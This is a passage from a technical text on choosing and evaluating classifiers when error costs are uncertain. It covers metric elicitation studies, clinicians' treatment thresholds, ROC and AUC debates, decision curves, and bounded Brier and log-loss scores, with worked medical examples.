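Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, turned comparisons like these into a systematic search, which they call metric elicitation. They assume that a person has fixed weights for true positives and true negatives but can't state them, and that the person can tell which of two confusion matrices is better. The search needs a model that gives each case a probability. Each ratio of weights has one best threshold on that probability, so the ratio can be worked out from the threshold whose results the person likes best.

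In terms of thresholds, the search works as follows:

1. Start with the range from 0 to 100% and mark five evenly spaced thresholds, including both ends.
2. Compute the confusion matrix that the model produces at each threshold.
3. Show the person the four pairs of neighbouring matrices and ask which of each pair is better.
4. Keep half of the range. If the favourite is the first or second threshold, keep the lower half. If it is the third, keep the middle half, and if it is the fourth or fifth, keep the upper half.
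5. Repeat with the new range until it is narrower than a chosen tolerance, then take its midpoint.

Step 4 works because, as the threshold rises, the value of the results climbs to a single peak and then falls. The favourite of the five must therefore be next to the peak.

For someone who thinks a miss is six times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 1/7, or 14.3%. If this person always prefers the threshold nearest to that, a search with a tolerance of 5 percentage points goes like this:

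| Round | Thresholds compared | Favourite | Range kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 25, 50, 75, 100% | 25% | 0–50% |
| 2 | 0, 12.5, 25, 37.5, 50% | 12.5% | 0–25% |
| 3 | 0, 6.3, 12.5, 18.8, 25% | 12.5% | 6.3–18.8% |
| 4 | 6.3, 9.4, 12.5, 15.6, 18.8% | 15.6% | 12.5–18.8% |
| 5 | 12.5, 14.1, 15.6, 17.2, 18.8% | 14.1% | 12.5–15.6% |

The midpoint is 14.1%, which implies a ratio of 6.1. That took 20 comparisons, and each further halving of the range takes four more. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can reduce the number of comparisons by more than a constant factor.

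They also allow for mistakes, assuming that a person may answer wrongly only when two matrices are almost equally good. The error in the final weights then grows with the square root of the difference that the person can't detect. This rate is unfavourable when the difference is small. It arises because the value is nearly flat around its peak, so quite different thresholds give almost equally good results. For the same reason, such an error does little harm if the person then uses the resulting threshold with the same model.

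However, converting the threshold to a ratio relies on the model being calibrated. The person sees only counts, and the algorithm infers the ratio from the threshold that produced them. If the true probability is 30% when the model predicts 14%, someone who prefers the counts at the 14% threshold has revealed a ratio of 2.3, not 6.

### The ten-person study

Hiranandani and colleagues tested the search on simulated people with known weights, and it recovered the weights almost exactly. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) reported the first test on real people in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*. Ten subjects, aged 25 to 28, compared pairs of hypothetical computer systems for diagnosing cancer. A flow chart and a bar chart showed each system's results for 100 patients. The confusion matrices came from a model trained on real breast-cancer data. After the search, the subjects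 answered fifteen more questions about random pairs, without knowing that the purpose had changed. Ali and colleagues then counted how often the elicited weights predicted these answers.

| Elicited threshold | Miss compared with a false alarm | Subjects | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 31 times as bad | 2 | 87%, 100% |
| 12.5% | 7 times | 3 | 87%, 93%, 93% |
| 14.1% | 6.1 times | 3 | 87%, 100%, 100% |
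| 32.8% | 2.0 times | 1 | 73% |
| 35.9% | 1.8 times | 1 | 87% |

Overall, the weights correctly predicted 136 of 150 answers. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that it's hard to know how good this is without a baseline. Most subjects said afterwards that they had preferred the system with fewer missed cancers, so a program that always picked that system might have predicted nearly as well. It would also help to test each subject's weights on the other subjects' answers. If they predict those answers about as well as the other subjects' own weights do, then we can't use the fifteen questions to distinguish a ratio of 2 from a ratio of 31.

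The ratios at the top of the table are also much less precise than those at the bottom. Every search ended with a range of probabilities about 3 percentage points wide. For the subjects at 3.1%, the range runs from 1.6% to 4.7%, so the ratio could be anywhere from 20 to 63. For the subject at 35.9%, the ratio is between 1.7 and 1.9. A search that halves the range of odds instead of probabilities would make the precision of the ratios more even.

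In interviews, all ten subjects said that a missed cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse. They found it easier to compare two systems. Hiranandani's thesis, *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (2021), describes the same study at greater length and adds that subjects seemed to take longer over pairs that were close together. This fits the assumption that mistakes happen on such pairs. Some subjects who knew machine learning took "labelled as high risk" to mean that the patient really had cancer. One subject wanted to know the financial and emotional burden of a false alarm and the side effects of the drugs.

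As that last request shows, the subjects lacked a description of what happens to a patient after either error, so each ratio they gave mixes a guess about the consequences with a judgement of how bad they are. Direct accounting and QALYs separate the two.

### What people have tested and what computers have

Hiranandani's thesis extends the search to more than two classes, to fairness between groups and to metrics whose weights change with the error rates. Its only study with people is the one with ten subjects. Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues (2025), in *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation*, add features of the classifier, such as its price or speed, and search for the weight of each feature in turn. With synthetic data and simulated answers, the method recovered the weights after 120 comparisons with two classes and two extra features, and after 200 with three of each. These counts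 are for a tolerance of 0.001, which is far finer than a person could manage. At Ali and colleagues' tolerance of 0.05, the counts would be 60 and 100, still a long session for a busy doctor. The method also assumes that each feature's value rises linearly and that the tradeoff between the feature and accuracy is known.

Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, come closest to eliciting a value for abstention. Their classifiers may give a vague answer, such as "shirt or coat", and they want to know how much a correct vague answer is worth. With only two classes, a vague answer includes both, which is the same as abstaining. One of their examples is a choice between a classifier that is right on 80% of cases and wrong on the rest, and a cautious one that is right on 65%, wrong on 15% and undecided on 20%. In every 100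 cases, the cautious one gives 15 fewer right answers and 5 fewer wrong ones. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the two classifiers are equal when abstaining is worth 0.75, so anyone who prefers the cautious one values abstaining at more than 0.75.

Their procedure shows people actual cases because non-experts may find proportions hard to compare. It estimates the value a person gives a vague answer by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. At each step, it picks a small set of cases on which the two classifiers would tie if the value were in the middle of the remaining range, asks which classifier did better, and discards the half that the person's choice rules out. In tests on six datasets, each question needed 4 to 12 cases, and five questions needed 32 to 42 in total. These tests also used a simulated user. Real users may not fit the formula, which gives every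 wrong answer a value of zero. Lopes de Souza and colleagues point out that someone might prefer a vague wrong answer to a precise wrong one, because the vagueness is a warning.

*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) derives a cost for each case from disagreement among the people who labelled it, instead of asking people about costs. The classifiers it tested did significantly better by this measure than by plain error rate. Disagreement shows that a case is hard to label, but a mistake on it could still do serious harm, as when two radiologists disagree about a scan on which the patient's life depends.

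### Three questions that price abstention

A binary classifier needs only one ratio, but the option to abstain adds two more numbers. Three questions can supply all three. For a disease and a specialist, they are:

1. If no specialist were available, at what chance of disease would you be torn between treating the patient and sending them home?
2. With a specialist available, at what low chance would you be torn between sending the patient home and referring them?
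3. At what high chance would you be torn between referring the patient and treating them straight away?

The answers are the forced-choice threshold and the two edges of the abstention range. Convert each probability to odds and call them t, a and b. From the threshold formulas given earlier,

t = cFP / cFN, a = r0 / (cFN − r1), b = (cFP − r0) / r1.

The unit is arbitrary, so set cFP to 10. The first equation gives cFN = 10/t. Eliminating r0 from the other two gives

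r1 = (cFP − a × cFN) / (b − a),

and then r0 = a × (cFN − r1).

Suppose a doctor answers 16.7%, 4.3% and 61.5%, which are odds of 0.2, 2/45 and 1.6. Then cFN is 10/0.2 = 50. The cost of abstaining is r1 = (10 − 2.22)/(1.6 − 0.044) = 5 on a positive case and r0 = (2/45) × 45 = 2 on a negative case. These are the costs used to calculate the thresholds in the worked example.

We can also check the answers for consistency. The forced-choice threshold has to lie between the two edges, or one of the abstention costs comes out negative. But the method can't correct a poor answer that passes this check. If the doctor had answered the second question with 10% instead of 4.3%, r0 would have been 5.2 and r1 would have been 3.0. People like round numbers, and at the low end of the scale a round number can be off by a factor of two.

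Cai, Ebell and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza*, measured both edges for 202 American clinicians. Each clinician read descriptions of patients who had phoned with flu symptoms, estimated the chance of flu, and chose between advising rest at home, asking the patient to come in, and starting treatment by phone. The clinicians as a group switched from rest to a visit at 24% and from a visit to treatment at 63%. These edges do not determine the costs without the forced-choice threshold, which one more question would have supplied. With cFP at 10, a forced-choice threshold of 40% would imply r1 = 3.9 and r0 = 3.5, and a threshold of 30% would imply r1 = 2.0 and r0 = 6.6.

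An earlier study of flu patients in doctors' offices, where finding out more meant a rapid test, had put the edges at 5% and 55%. The rise in the lower edge makes sense if a visit costs more than a test, but that difference alone should have lowered the upper edge, which also rose. Treating someone over the phone may have felt riskier, or the two groups of clinicians may have differed.

The clinicians were also poor at estimating probabilities. Only 23% of their estimates were within a quarter of the figure from a validated risk score, and 56% were too high. If a clinician says "24%" about patients whose real chance is 15%, the clinician's threshold is lower than it seems. The problem was small in this study, since the edges were 26% and 59% once the clinicians were given the probabilities.

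### What doctors say, calculate and do

Tuberculosis shows how far a stated threshold can be from a calculated one. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, reviewed five studies of how likely the disease should be before a doctor treats it without further tests. Two of them asked health professionals for a threshold directly, then asked for their estimates of the harms and calculated a threshold from those:

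| | Rwanda (28 people) | India, Pakistan and Bangladesh (242 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated directly | 52.5% | 25% |
| Calculated from their own estimates of harm | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| The same, with financial cost and regret added | 11.9% | 2.0% |
| Calculated from published figures | 2.7% | 5.9% |

A threshold of 52.5% means that treating a healthy person is slightly worse than leaving a tuberculosis patient untreated, while a threshold of 2.8% means that leaving the patient untreated is about 35 times as bad as treating a healthy person. The same 28 people gave both answers. Their estimates of the individual harms led to about the same threshold as the published figures, so de Rooij and colleagues suggest that people have trouble combining the harms into a single number.

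They also suggest regret as an explanation, because doctors seem to mind a death caused by needless treatment more than one caused by withholding treatment. This fits the Rwandan study, where adding cost and regret raised the calculated threshold fourfold, but not the other study, where the threshold fell. Even in Rwanda, regret closed less than a fifth of the gap.

The doctors aren't necessarily wrong. *The threshold model revisited* notes that calculated thresholds have generally seemed implausible compared with those seen in practice, possibly because people don't follow expected utility theory. Or the calculation may leave something out. A doctor who treats everyone with a 3% chance of tuberculosis will treat about 32 people without it for each patient with it, and a small clinic may not have enough drugs or staff for that. When the calculated and observed thresholds differ, it is sensible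 to show people both and ask what the calculation missed.

Vignettes, which describe individual patients, are closer to practice than a direct question. In a South African study that de Rooij and colleagues review, clinicians decided what to do for hypothetical patients with HIV who might have tuberculosis. Their threshold for treating was about 80% for a stable hospital patient and 3.4% for an unstable one. A single stated figure for "tuberculosis" therefore averages over patients who need very different value matrices. A stable patient can also wait, so deciding not to treat today is much less harmful than a true miss.

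*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (Jacobs, Keter and colleagues, 2023) compared vignettes with a group exercise among postgraduate health students. In the exercise, a group lists and discusses every harm of acting wrongly and of failing to act, and then each member divides 100 points among those harms. The share of points given to the harms of acting wrongly is the threshold, F/(F + M). On whether to treat for a drug-resistant form of tuberculosis, four groups reached thresholds between 50% and 53%, one of them after a first attempt gave 61%. Vignettes given to students in the same classes produced a threshold of 36%. The students therefore rated the two errors about equally bad in the exercise, but their answers to the vignettes implied that failing to treat was nearly twice as bad as treating wrongly.

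The way a group lists the harms may affect the threshold it arrives at. Two groups considered when to switch HIV patients to stronger drugs. One listed 4 harms of switching wrongly and 7 of failing to switch, and its threshold was 24%. The other listed 7 and 6, and its threshold was 46%, or 42% on a second try. Spreading the points evenly over the listed harms would have given thresholds of 36% and 54%, so part of the difference could come from how finely each group divided up the harms. That can't explain everything, because a group discussing isolation for COVID-19 listed more harms of isolating people wrongly than of failing to isolate them, but gave the harms of wrongful isolation less than half of the points.

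None of these studies followed doctors treating real patients. The 51% and 36% figures come from two kinds of classroom exercise, and actual practice could differ from both.

### Whose values count

The person who answers the questions is often not the one who suffers the errors. In an example from Bhateja and colleagues, a doctor prefers a fast model in order to treat more patients, while each patient would rather have an accurate one. An employee may likewise choose an expensive model that the employer pays for. Bhateja and colleagues also worry that people will blame the algorithm for a choice that reflects their own preferences. They propose training users to think about everyone affected and telling those affected how the tool works. Both would help, but would leave the choice with the same person.

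In Boone and colleagues' survey, patients accepted 3.4 times as many false alarms per cancer as professionals did. A screening programme run on the professionals' values would miss cancers that most patients would accept more false alarms to find. The professionals' answers are probably better informed, because they know more about what a needless colonoscopy involves and only 3 of the 50 refused to trade missed cancers against false alarms. But a survey can give patients the information they lack. *Application of GRADE* describes asking a guideline panel for its testing and treatment thresholds for cow's milk allergy, so the panel answers on behalf of families who had no part in setting those thresholds. Jacobs and colleagues had no patients in their groups either, and say that future studies should include them.

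Asking patients before screening has an advantage: they don't yet know who will have the cancer and who will have the needless colonoscopy, so each person weighs both errors on their own behalf. Police face recognition lacks this advantage, because a person wrongly identified suffers all the harm of the false alarm, while the benefit of a correct match goes mostly to others. Some groups are also far more likely to be misidentified. If only the police or only the majority supplied the values, they would be deciding how much weight to give to harm suffered by other people.

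Even when the right people answer, the result depends on how their answers are combined. The average of the ten thresholds in Ali and colleagues' study is 15.5%, which implies that a miss is 5.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The average of the ten ratios is 10.5, because two subjects with ratios of 31 raise it so much. The median ratio is about 6.5. Before choosing among these, it would help to know why the subjects disagreed. Some may have thought that a missed cancer is usually found at the next check-up, and others that it kills the patient. Evidence can settle that kind of disagreement, and the subjects could then answer again knowing the same facts.

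## Comparing classifiers when the values are uncertain

Even after careful elicitation, a hospital might conclude only that a miss is between 2 and 18 times as bad as a false alarm. How it should compare classifiers then depends on whether anyone will know the ratio by the time the classifier is in use.

### Costs that stay unknown and costs that become known

Suppose a false alarm costs 10 and a miss costs either 20 or 180, with equal probability. A developer is choosing between a blood test that reads positive or negative and a model that outputs a probability. On 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, the results are:

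| | Misses | False alarms | Total if a miss costs 20 | Total if a miss costs 180 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test | 10 | 50 | 700 | 2,300 | 1,500 |
| Model, high threshold | 25 | 10 | 600 | 4,600 | 2,600 |
| Model, low threshold | 3 | 130 | 1,360 | 1,840 | 1,600 |

If the disease is new, it may take years to learn how much harm a miss does, and until then the same threshold has to be used for everyone. Dyrland and colleagues show that the right method in this case is to average the possible value matrices, weighting each by its probability, and treat the result as if it were certain. The average cost of a miss is 100, so the blood test costs 1,500 and the model at least 1,600. The developer should therefore choose the test.

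But the developer may be the only one who is uncertain about the costs. Suppose one hospital sees every patient again within a week, so a miss there costs 20, while another rarely sees a patient twice, so a miss there costs 180. Each hospital knows its own cost and sets the model's threshold accordingly. The model then costs 600 in the first hospital and 1,840 in the second, an average of 1,220. The blood test has no threshold to adjust and still costs 1,500, so the model is now better.

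Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) give the general rule of setting thresholds using whatever information will be available when the classifiers are used, and then comparing their expected losses.

Cost matrices must be in a common unit before they are averaged. In the unit used here, a false alarm always costs 10, and the averaged matrix gives a threshold of 10/110, or 9.1%. Averaging the two thresholds instead (33.3% and 5.3%) would give 19.3%, and rescaling both matrices so that a miss costs 1 before averaging them would give 21.7%. Rescaling a single matrix doesn't change its threshold, but rescaling several by different amounts changes their relative weights in the average. The method also assumes that the costs are independent of the case's class. If the more harmful version of the disease were also the more common one, it would need more weight.

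Dyrland and colleagues point out that if the uncertainty is the same for both classes, the average matrix has equal error costs and average value reduces to accuracy. Accuracy is therefore the right metric for someone who has no idea which error is worse and won't find out before using the classifier. Most people know more than that. For example, a doctor who can't say how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm still knows that it is worse. In Dyrland and colleagues' simulation, rough guesses at the values did better than accuracy.

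### ROC curves and the slope that encodes the costs

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a classifier's hit rate (recall) against its false-alarm rate at every threshold. Lowering the threshold moves the classifier up and to the right along the curve.

Two binary tests, A and B, screen 1,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. A finds 90 of the ill with 300 false alarms, and B finds 80 with 150 false alarms. Each test has only one threshold, so it appears as a single point on the plot. A has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.33, and B has rates of 0.80 and 0.17.

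Let π be the prevalence, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Raising the hit rate by a small amount Δt saves π × M × Δt per person, and raising the false-alarm rate by Δf costs (1 − π) × F × Δf. The two cancel when

Δt / Δf = (1 − π) × F / (π × M).

Points on a line with this slope therefore all have the same average value, and higher lines are better. A classifier's best threshold is at the point where the line, slid down from the top left, first touches its curve. The better of two classifiers is the one whose curve touches the higher line. Prevalence and costs affect the comparison only through the slope. Dyrland and colleagues draw two crossing curves to illustrate this. The same curve is better whether positive and negative cases are equally common and errors on the positive ones cost four times as much, or errors cost the same and 80% of cases are positive, because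 the slope is 1/4 in both situations.

The line from B to A has a slope of 0.10/0.167 = 0.6. At a prevalence of 10%, the slope of the equal-value lines is 9 × F/M. If a false alarm is a ninth as bad as a miss, this slope is 1, which is greater than 0.6, so B is better. If it is a nineteenth as bad, the slope is 0.47, which is less than 0.6, so A is better.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarises the whole curve in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. For a binary test, the curve consists of straight lines from the bottom left corner to the test's point and on to the top right, which gives A an area of 0.78 and B an area of 0.82. But A is more valuable than B to anyone for whom a false alarm is a nineteenth as bad as a miss.

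If one classifier's curve is above another's everywhere, that classifier is better whatever the costs, and the area under the curve ranks the two correctly. In *Measuring classifier performance*, Hand (2009) argues that such cases are rare because people mostly compare classifiers of similar quality, whose curves are likely to cross. Hand cites a comparison on ten datasets in which one classifier dominated all the others on only one dataset.

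### The dispute over the area

Hand's main objection goes beyond crossing curves. The area can be written as an average cost over many thresholds, but the thresholds come from the classifier itself. Rescale the error costs so that a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c, which makes c the best threshold. For a calibrated classifier,

AUC = 1 − (average cost) / (2 × π × (1 − π)),

where the average is over values of c drawn from the classifier's own predicted probabilities.

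The earlier section on confusion matrices described two calibrated systems for recognising cancerous blood cells. One assigns each image a probability of 21% or 79%, and the other assigns 0%, 50% or 100%. The two-level system's area of 0.79 reflects its cost at thresholds of 21% and 79%, while the three-level system's area of 0.78 reflects its cost at 0%, 50% and 100%. Comparing the areas therefore compares one system's performance for one set of users with the other's performance for a different set. For someone with a threshold of 25%, the three-level system is more valuable, despite its smaller area.

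Hand compares this to measuring people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person's height. How bad a missed fraud is compared with a false alarm depends on the bank and its customers, so it should be the same for every classifier being compared.

Hand proposes the H measure as a replacement, which averages cost over a fixed distribution of c. The default, a Beta(2,2) distribution, gives the most weight to c = 50% and very little to values near 0 or 100%. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) replaces this default with a lopsided one when one class is rarer than the other. It also repeats Hand's advice to report two versions, one using the default and one using the researcher's own beliefs about the costs. The new default brings back a problem with balanced accuracy, because the weights on the two errors again depend on how common the classes are.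 The version based on the researcher's own beliefs avoids this problem.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the trouble comes from Hand's assumption that users always choose the best threshold for their costs. They imagine a user who instead picks a case at random and uses its score as the threshold, while c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With errors scaled so that both cost 1 when c is one half, the expected loss is

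2 × π × (1 − π) × (1 − AUC) + (π² + (1 − π)²) / 2.

This average cost falls steadily as the area grows, and the distributions of c and of the chosen case are the same for every classifier. So the area does have a consistent meaning as a measure of it.

However, this reply assumes a strange user, who sets thresholds without any regard to costs. With equal class sizes, even a perfect ranking then gives an expected loss of 0.25. Flach and colleagues are right that real users often miss the best threshold, since one chosen on validation data may not suit new data. But they usually come close to it, and they don't choose at random. The reply answers the charge that the area under the curve is incoherent, but it doesn't give a hospital a reason to choose a classifier by that area.

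Other ways of choosing a threshold lead to other metrics. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) shows that choosing a threshold uniformly at random between 0 and 1 makes the expected loss equal to the mean absolute error of the predicted probabilities. *Technical Note* (2011), on drawing ROC curves in terms of cost, considers users who let their costs determine what share of cases to flag. Their expected loss also falls as the area under the ROC curve grows, but their thresholds are not always the best ones. In one example, they change thresholds at c = 36% when they should have changed at 25%.

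The AUC does suit one practical problem, which is choosing the highest-ranked patients for a programme when the number of places is unknown. Hand notes that if every share from none to all of the patients is equally likely, the average hit rate is π/2 + (1 − π) × AUC. Flores and colleagues also recommend the AUC when there is a quota of varying size. Even here, an average over a narrower range of shares would often be better, because a programme with 20 to 50 places for 1,000 patients will never take anyone ranked below 50th.

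### Decision curves

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, so that users can look up their own. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin introduced the method in 2006 as a middle way between statistical measures, which don't directly show clinical value, and full decision analyses, which are too unwieldy for routine use. With false positives weighted by the odds of the threshold, as before, the net benefits of the two binary tests are

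A: 0.09 − 0.30 × odds

B: 0.08 − 0.15 × odds.

A decision curve also includes lines for two strategies that use no test. Treating everyone has a net benefit of 0.10 − 0.90 × odds here, and treating no one has a net benefit of zero.

| Threshold | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 0.087 | 0.074 | 0.057 | 0.015 | −0.110 |
| Test B | 0.078 | 0.072 | 0.063 | 0.043 | −0.020 |
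| Treat everyone | 0.091 | 0.053 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.500 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A finds 10 more ill people than B but raises 150 more false alarms, or 15 for each extra ill person found. So A is better when a miss is more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm, which means a threshold below 1/16, or 6.25%. The other two lines show that treating everyone is better than using A at thresholds below about 1.6%, and treating no one is better than using B above about 35%.

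At a threshold of 10%, B's lead of 0.0067 is worth as much as finding 6.7 more ill people per 1,000 with no extra false alarms.

A hospital that can place its threshold between 8% and 20% can choose B without narrowing the range further, because B is best throughout. If its range is 4% to 10%, the curves cross inside it, and the hospital has to narrow the range or average over it. *Decision curve analysis revisited* notes that the threshold is typically subjective and varies between clinicians and between patients, so a wide range may reflect differences among users that further research won't remove.

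*Decision curve analysis* explains that, for a model that outputs probabilities, the threshold determines both which patients count as positive and how much weight each false alarm gets. The decision curve therefore takes account of calibration. The paper compares two models for predicting prostate cancer on biopsy. One has a larger area than the other (0.67 against 0.61) but is somewhat miscalibrated. Net benefit reflects both area and calibration, neither of which can settle which model to use.

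Ferrer prefers normalised expected cost to net benefit because a normalised cost of 1 always means "no better than ignoring the input". At a threshold of 10%, A scores 0.43 and B scores 0.37. The treat-all and treat-none lines on a decision curve also show whether a classifier does better than ignoring the input, but a single net benefit reported without them does not.

### What the Brier score and log loss average over

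The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. It is also an average of the classifier's loss over possible misclassification costs, although costs do not appear in its formula.

Let a false alarm again cost c and a miss 1 − c, and suppose that the user takes the model's probabilities at face value and so uses c as the threshold. A positive case with a predicted probability s is missed whenever c is above s. If all values of c from 0 to 1 are equally likely, its average cost is

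∫ (1 − c) dc from s to 1 = (1 − s)² / 2.

A negative case produces a false alarm whenever c is below s, at an average cost of s²/2. Both are half the squared error, so the average cost over all cases is half the Brier score. (Flores and colleagues leave out the half in their main text, although the proof in their appendix has the factor of 2. Rankings are the same either way.)

Log loss is the average of −ln(the probability that the model gave to the true class). It also averages cost over c, but with a weight of 1/(c × (1 − c)), which is large when c is near 0 or 1, so all log-odds of c count equally. For example, log loss gives the same total weight to the cases where a miss is 1 to 10 times as bad as a false alarm as to those where it is 10 to 100 times as bad. The Brier score gives about 41% of its total weight to the first range and 8% to the second. Log loss therefore penalizes confident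 mistakes more heavily. If a positive case had a predicted probability of 1% instead of 10%, its squared error would rise from 0.81 to 0.98, while its log loss would double from 2.3 to 4.6.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. They reward calibration as well as ranking, unlike the area under the ROC curve, which stays the same if every probability is halved.

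Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, warns against comparing scores from different populations. If every patient's true risk is 50%, perfect forecasts have an expected score of 0.25. If half the patients are certain to fall ill and the rest are certain not to, perfect forecasts score 0. Hoessly also repeats an example in which an event has a true probability of 10%. A forecast of 0% has an expected score of 0.1000 and a forecast of 25% has 0.1125, so 0% scores better. A doctor with a treatment threshold of 5% should still prefer the 25% forecast, because it leads to treatment, which a 10% risk justifies. The 0% forecast leads to the wrong decision only for thresholds between 0 and 10%, and the 25% forecast only for those between 10% and 25%, but the Brier score includes both ranges.

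### The objection from medicine

Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, built a whole set of such cases. In one, surgeons want to know whether a cancer has spread to the lymph nodes, as it has in 20% of patients. Removing the nodes does little harm, and missing the spread leads to a recurrence. One test is sensitive and the other is specific:

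| | Cases found | False-alarm rate | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at 5% (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 95% | 50% | 0.41 | 0.169 |
| Specific test | 50% | 5% | 0.14 | 0.098 |
| Treat everyone | 100% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.158 |

The Brier score ranks the test that misses half the patients whose cancer has spread above the other test. It still does so when calibrated probabilities replace the tests' yes-or-no answers (0.117 against 0.139, where lower is better). It also ranks a model that underestimates every patient's risk above one that overestimates it, although overestimating is safer here. Assel and Vickers (2025) report a similar failing of F1 in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*.

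Assel and colleagues attribute the result to the Brier score's dependence on prevalence. The way the score averages over costs explains it more exactly. Per 1,000 patients, the sensitive test finds 90 more cases and raises 360 more false alarms, or four for each extra case, so it is better at thresholds below 20% and worse above. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so four-fifths of its weight falls on thresholds where the specific test is better. It gives a threshold of 60% as much weight as one of 5%, although no surgeon in this example would use 60%.

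Assel and colleagues object to using the Brier score to decide which test or model to adopt in the clinic. They say that they have no general objection to it and use it themselves in the early stages of building models.

### Averaging over a plausible range

Flores and colleagues accept the example but draw a different conclusion, which is to keep the averaging and restrict it to thresholds that somebody might use. If a and b are the ends of the range, the average cost is

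[average of (y − clip(s))² − average of (y − clip(y))²] / (2 × (b − a)),

where y is 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one, and clipping raises any number below a to a and lowers any number above b to b. Take a range of 5% to 20% and an ill patient with a predicted risk of 10%. The clipped prediction is still 0.10, and the clipped outcome is 0.20. The patient contributes (0.9² − 0.8²)/0.3 = 0.57. A direct calculation agrees. Thresholds between 10% and 20%, two-thirds of the range, would miss this patient, at an average cost of 0.85.

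Patients with predicted risks of 30% and 90% both get treatment at every threshold in the range, so the bounded score doesn't distinguish between those predictions. This is appropriate if the range is right, but it makes the score a poor guide for anyone whose threshold is outside it.

Flores and colleagues recomputed the lymph-node example with the range of 5% to 20%. The sensitive test now does better, scoring 0.12 against 0.18 for the specific one (lower is better). The ranking of all the tests and models was close to the ranking by net benefit at 5%, except for treating everyone, which does well at 5% but has no net benefit at 20%.

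One could also average net benefit itself over the range. Flores and colleagues object that this average has no clear interpretation when patients differ. On their scale, net benefit is π − cost/(1 − c), so averaging it gives more weight to higher thresholds. Their version suits patients who agree on how bad the untreated disease is but disagree about the burden of treatment, as men with prostate cancer may disagree about side effects. With net benefit, the gain from treating an ill patient is instead the same for everyone. The distinction is sound but has little effect at low thresholds, because the weight 1/(1 − c) rises only from 1.05 at a threshold of 5% to 1.25 at 20%.

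Their real example concerns a drug that can prevent breast cancer. Guidelines and papers recommend it above a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. They compared two published models and two of their own, one of which they had modified to focus on a threshold of 2%:

| | Three ordinary models | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.574 to 0.606 | 0.591 |
| Brier score | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
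| Log loss | 0.155 to 0.156 | 0.193 |
| Bounded Brier score, 1.66% to 3% | 0.000662 | 0.000545 |
| Bounded log loss, 1.66% to 3% | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |

The modified model is worst by the ordinary Brier score and log loss but best within the range that matters. Flores and colleagues don't compare it with treating every woman. Under that policy, a woman without cancer adds 0.03² − 0.0166² = 0.00062 to the bounded Brier score and a woman with cancer adds nothing, so the score cannot exceed 0.00062. The three ordinary models do worse than this, assuming, as the size of the printed scores suggests, that they are not divided by the width of the range. The reversal is real, but the modified model beat only models that are worse in this range than giving the drug to everyone. A decision curve with a treat-all line would have shown this.

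Choosing the range still takes judgement, which the elicitation methods of the previous section can supply. Flores and colleagues argue that experts can name two plausible limits more easily than they can specify a Beta distribution, which also requires a figure for how spread out the costs are. It is sensible to check whether moving the limits a little changes the ranking. In the breast-cancer example, the ranking changed only when the range became much wider.

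### What researchers report

Flores and colleagues say that in most real uses the threshold is uncertain and each case is decided separately, which calls for a Brier score or log loss, preferably bounded. To find out what researchers use instead, they ran the survey mentioned earlier, which covered 2,610 papers from the 2024 ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health) conferences. They used the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku to record, from the text of each paper, whether it involved a binary classifier and which metrics it reported. They then had a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reread the papers with binary classifiers, and they checked a handful by hand.

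| Share of papers with binary classifiers | ICML | FAccT | CHIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.8% | 61.3% | 33.6% |
| Area under the ROC curve | not given | not given | 78.8% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 8.7% | 2.9% | 27.7% |

Proper scoring rules appeared in fewer than 15% of papers, and in fewer than 5% at ICML.

The figures for accuracy and the two areas are probably about right, since the hand checks found those metrics reported well. Those for scoring rules are less certain. Haiku was told to look for the Brier score and net benefit, but neither was on the list of permitted names for its final answer, so a Brier score could have been recorded as "mean squared error" or not at all. The survey also didn't establish how many papers used the wrong metric for their setting. Sonnet judged that nearly all the decisions were separate, but Flores and colleagues left this out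 of their summary because the judgment required more complex reasoning.

### Adding the option to abstain

ROC curves, decision curves and bounded scores assume two decisions. They need some adaptation for a classifier that can abstain, because it has two thresholds. Expected cost can be used with more than two decisions. Ferrer's example has three: operate, send the patient home, or do more tests. Averaging value matrices also still works, with an abstention row added to each matrix.

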